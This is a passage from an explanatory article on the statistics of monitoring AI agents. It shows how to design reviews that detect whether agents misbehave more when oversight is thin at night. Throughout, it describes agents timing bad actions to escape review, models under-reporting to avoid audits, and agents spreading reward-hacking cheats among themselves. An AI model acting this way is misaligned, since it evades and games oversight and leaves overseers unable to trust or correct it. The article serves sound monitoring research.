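Distinguishing 5% from 1.25% takes about 335 reviews in each period. If the company keeps its 480 daytime reviews, it needs about 310 at night instead of 20.

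It can also spread the reviews over several days. The figures below assume a daytime rate of 1.25%. They compare the uneven plan with the even one, in which reviewers read 400 daytime and 100 night actions a day.

| True concentration ratio | Reviews needed in each period | Days needed, uneven plan | Days needed, even plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 335 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,845 | 63 | 14 |
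| 1.3 | 15,800 | 461 | 107 |

The even plan is more than four times as fast in most rows because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the night. Detecting a ratio of 1.3 would still take more than three months under the even plan.

According to the same guide, the most common mistake is assuming too large an effect. If the company expects a ratio of 4 and therefore plans a three-day study, but the true ratio is 2, the study has only about a 26% chance of detecting the effect.

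Real misconduct may also be much rarer than 1.25%, as Anthropic's figure of under 0.01% suggests. If the rates were 0.01% by day and 0.04% at night, the company would need about 43,600 reviews in each period. People can't read that many, so software would have to select the riskiest actions for review more often, and the company would have to weight the results to correct for that selection.

### Designs that can identify a cause

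Even a precise estimate of the concentration ratio does not show whether it results from a level, timing or opportunity effect. The designs below differ in which of these effects they can identify.

Reviewers can read every action in randomly chosen blocks of time. If the night lasts eight hours, an average night hour contains 250 actions and a daytime hour 500, so the daily budget covers two night hours or one daytime hour. Reviewers see complete sequences and don't need to weight actions within a block. If they draw the blocks from the log afterwards and in secret, the review doesn't change what the agents believe about oversight. With enough blocks, this design measures the ratio well, but it cannot identify any of the three effects by itself.

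A company can go further by varying the review rate at random. Each day, a random draw decides whether reviewers will read 20% or 1% of the coming night's actions. The draw has nothing to do with the tasks, so an opportunity effect cannot make the thinly reviewed nights worse on average. A comparison group of agents whose nights always get 20% then helps to distinguish the other two effects:

| Bad actions a night | Comparison group | Varied group, 20% nights | Varied group, 1% nights |
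|---|---|---|---|
| No response to review | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Level effect | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Timing effect | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If there is a timing effect, agents save bad actions for nights when review is thin, so their well-reviewed nights have fewer bad actions than the comparison group's. They can do this only if they know in advance that a night will be thinly reviewed and the actions can wait. Researchers should also count bad actions in a separate sample, drawn later at the same rate from every night's log. Otherwise, they would again find very few bad actions on thinly reviewed nights because few actions were checked.

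An experiment can vary what an agent is told about review separately from how much review takes place. If only the statement changes, any change in conduct comes from the agent's expectations. Changes that result from altering only the real review rate come from what reviewers do, such as stopping a bad run early.

The company can promise every agent the same amount of review and vary only the hours, so that the notice doesn't also hint at what the developer wants. It tells some agents that reviews cover actions taken from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and tells the others that reviews cover the remaining twelve hours. If the agents' task stays open all day, a timing effect would show up as bad actions moving to whichever hours the notice leaves out.

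Models can respond to audit rules of this kind when the payoffs are explicit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had five commercial models choose how to report which parts of an input had influenced their answers. Under one rule, calling a part important made a check of it more likely, and each check risked a lower score. Under another, the chance of a check didn't depend on the report. When the second rule replaced the first, the models switched almost completely from under-reporting to truthful reporting. The experiment spelled out the payoffs, so it does not show that agents at work would respond the same way.

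The last design uses a second record that the agent cannot affect, as satellite data did for air pollution. A cloud provider's own records of deletions, payments and password use cover the night as fully as the day, so the count of bad actions does not depend on who was reviewing. These records miss misconduct that leaves no trace in them. They can be used to measure whether bad actions cluster when review is thin. If the company also changes its review schedule, they can show whether the agent responds to oversight, much as the retirement of some air monitors revealed a response among polluters.

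### Harder tasks at night

Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of actions on easy tasks and 6% on hard ones, at any time of day. If 5% of daytime actions and 80% of night actions belong to hard tasks, the overall misconduct rates are 1.25% by day and 5% at night. The concentration ratio is 4, as in the example, even though oversight has no effect on how the agents behave.

Comparing similar tasks removes the misleading pattern, but only for differences the company has recorded. Assigning tasks to day or night at random is safer. The company can then measure the opportunity effect directly by comparing hard and easy tasks at the same review rate.

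A large ratio can mislead badly, as an American murder trial shows. In 1988, prosecutors accused Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse, of killing patients with potassium chloride. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) report in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that patients in her care were 47.5 times as likely to suffer cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. An epidemiologist put the odds of so many cardiac arrests happening by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted Bolding, finding that the statistics at most placed her at the scene. Tiny odds of a coincidence don't rule out other causes, such as a nurse being assigned sicker patients.

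### Bursts of misconduct

The intervals and sample sizes above treat bad actions as independent. But agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheating, so one cheat can lead to many finds. If the six daytime finds all came from one run, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) measured this problem on two popular AI benchmarks, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. Standard errors that accounted for these groups could be more than three times as large as those that did not. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having only a ninth of the data.

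The remedy is to treat each run, or each group of agents that share notes, as the unit of analysis. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouping also produces error bars that are too narrow when there are only a few groups, so a Bayesian model of the groups is safer.

Bursts of cheating can also spill over from one experimental period into the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. Starting each period with new agents and empty shared records should therefore remove most of the spillover.

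### Reviewers' mistakes

Suppose people read the night's actions last, when tiredness has cut their recognition rate from 70% to 55%. The measured rates of 1.25% and 5% would then correspond to true rates of 1.8% and 9.1%, and the concentration ratio would be 5.1 instead of 4.

False alarms can distort the ratio even more. Dobi and colleagues use a correction that allows for both kinds of error:

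true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, the corrected rates are 0.36% by day and 7.4% at night, and the night-to-day ratio rises to 20. Most of the actions flagged in the daytime sample would be false alarms. Few actions are flagged, so a second reviewer can check them all with little effort. Planting known bad actions in both samples makes it possible to estimate how often reviewers recognize them, and shuffling the samples together spreads the effects of reviewer fatigue evenly across both.

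Expectations can bias reviewers too. Green and colleagues warn that investigators who already suspect a nurse may see ambiguous deaths on that nurse's shifts as suspicious, and recommend temporarily withholding such facts from some of those involved. Reviewers who expect misconduct at night could make the same mistake, so the company should remove the time from each action before reviewers judge it.

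### Testing many time slots

A week has 168 hours. If an analyst compares each hour with the rest at the 5% level, about eight will appear unusual by chance alone. The analyst should name the suspected thin windows before looking at the data, or use one month to find a suspicious hour and the next to test it. The analyst could also divide the 5% threshold by 168, which requires much stronger evidence for each hour.

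Checking the results every morning and stopping as soon as they look significant causes the same problem, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. The simplest fix is to set the length of the study in advance. For testers who can't do that, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives limits on the rate of unseen failures that hold for all rounds of testing at once. It uses the same inverse weighting, so testers can change what they sample as they go.

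### When reviewers find nothing

If n independent reviews find no bad actions, the upper 95% limit on their rate is about 3/n. Twenty night reviews that find none are therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 15%. It would take about 240 such reviews to lower the limit to the daytime estimate of 1.25%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was as well as how many patients it covered. For agents, this means dividing the upper limit on the rate of bad actions by the share of bad actions that reviewers recognise. If reviewers recognise 70% of them, 20 clean reviews are consistent with a rate of up to about 21%.

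A clean result can still be useful evidence if the suspected rate is high enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this by comparing how likely the result is under two hypotheses. Twenty clean night reviews are about twice as likely at a night rate of 1.25% as at 5%, which is weak evidence for the lower rate, but 100 clean reviews are about 48 times as likely.

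The evidence is much weaker for rare harms. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 clean tests are only 1.3 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. If agents misbehaved once in 10,000 actions, a company that reviewed 3,500 random actions a week would find nothing in about 70% of weeks, even if its reviewers never missed a bad action.
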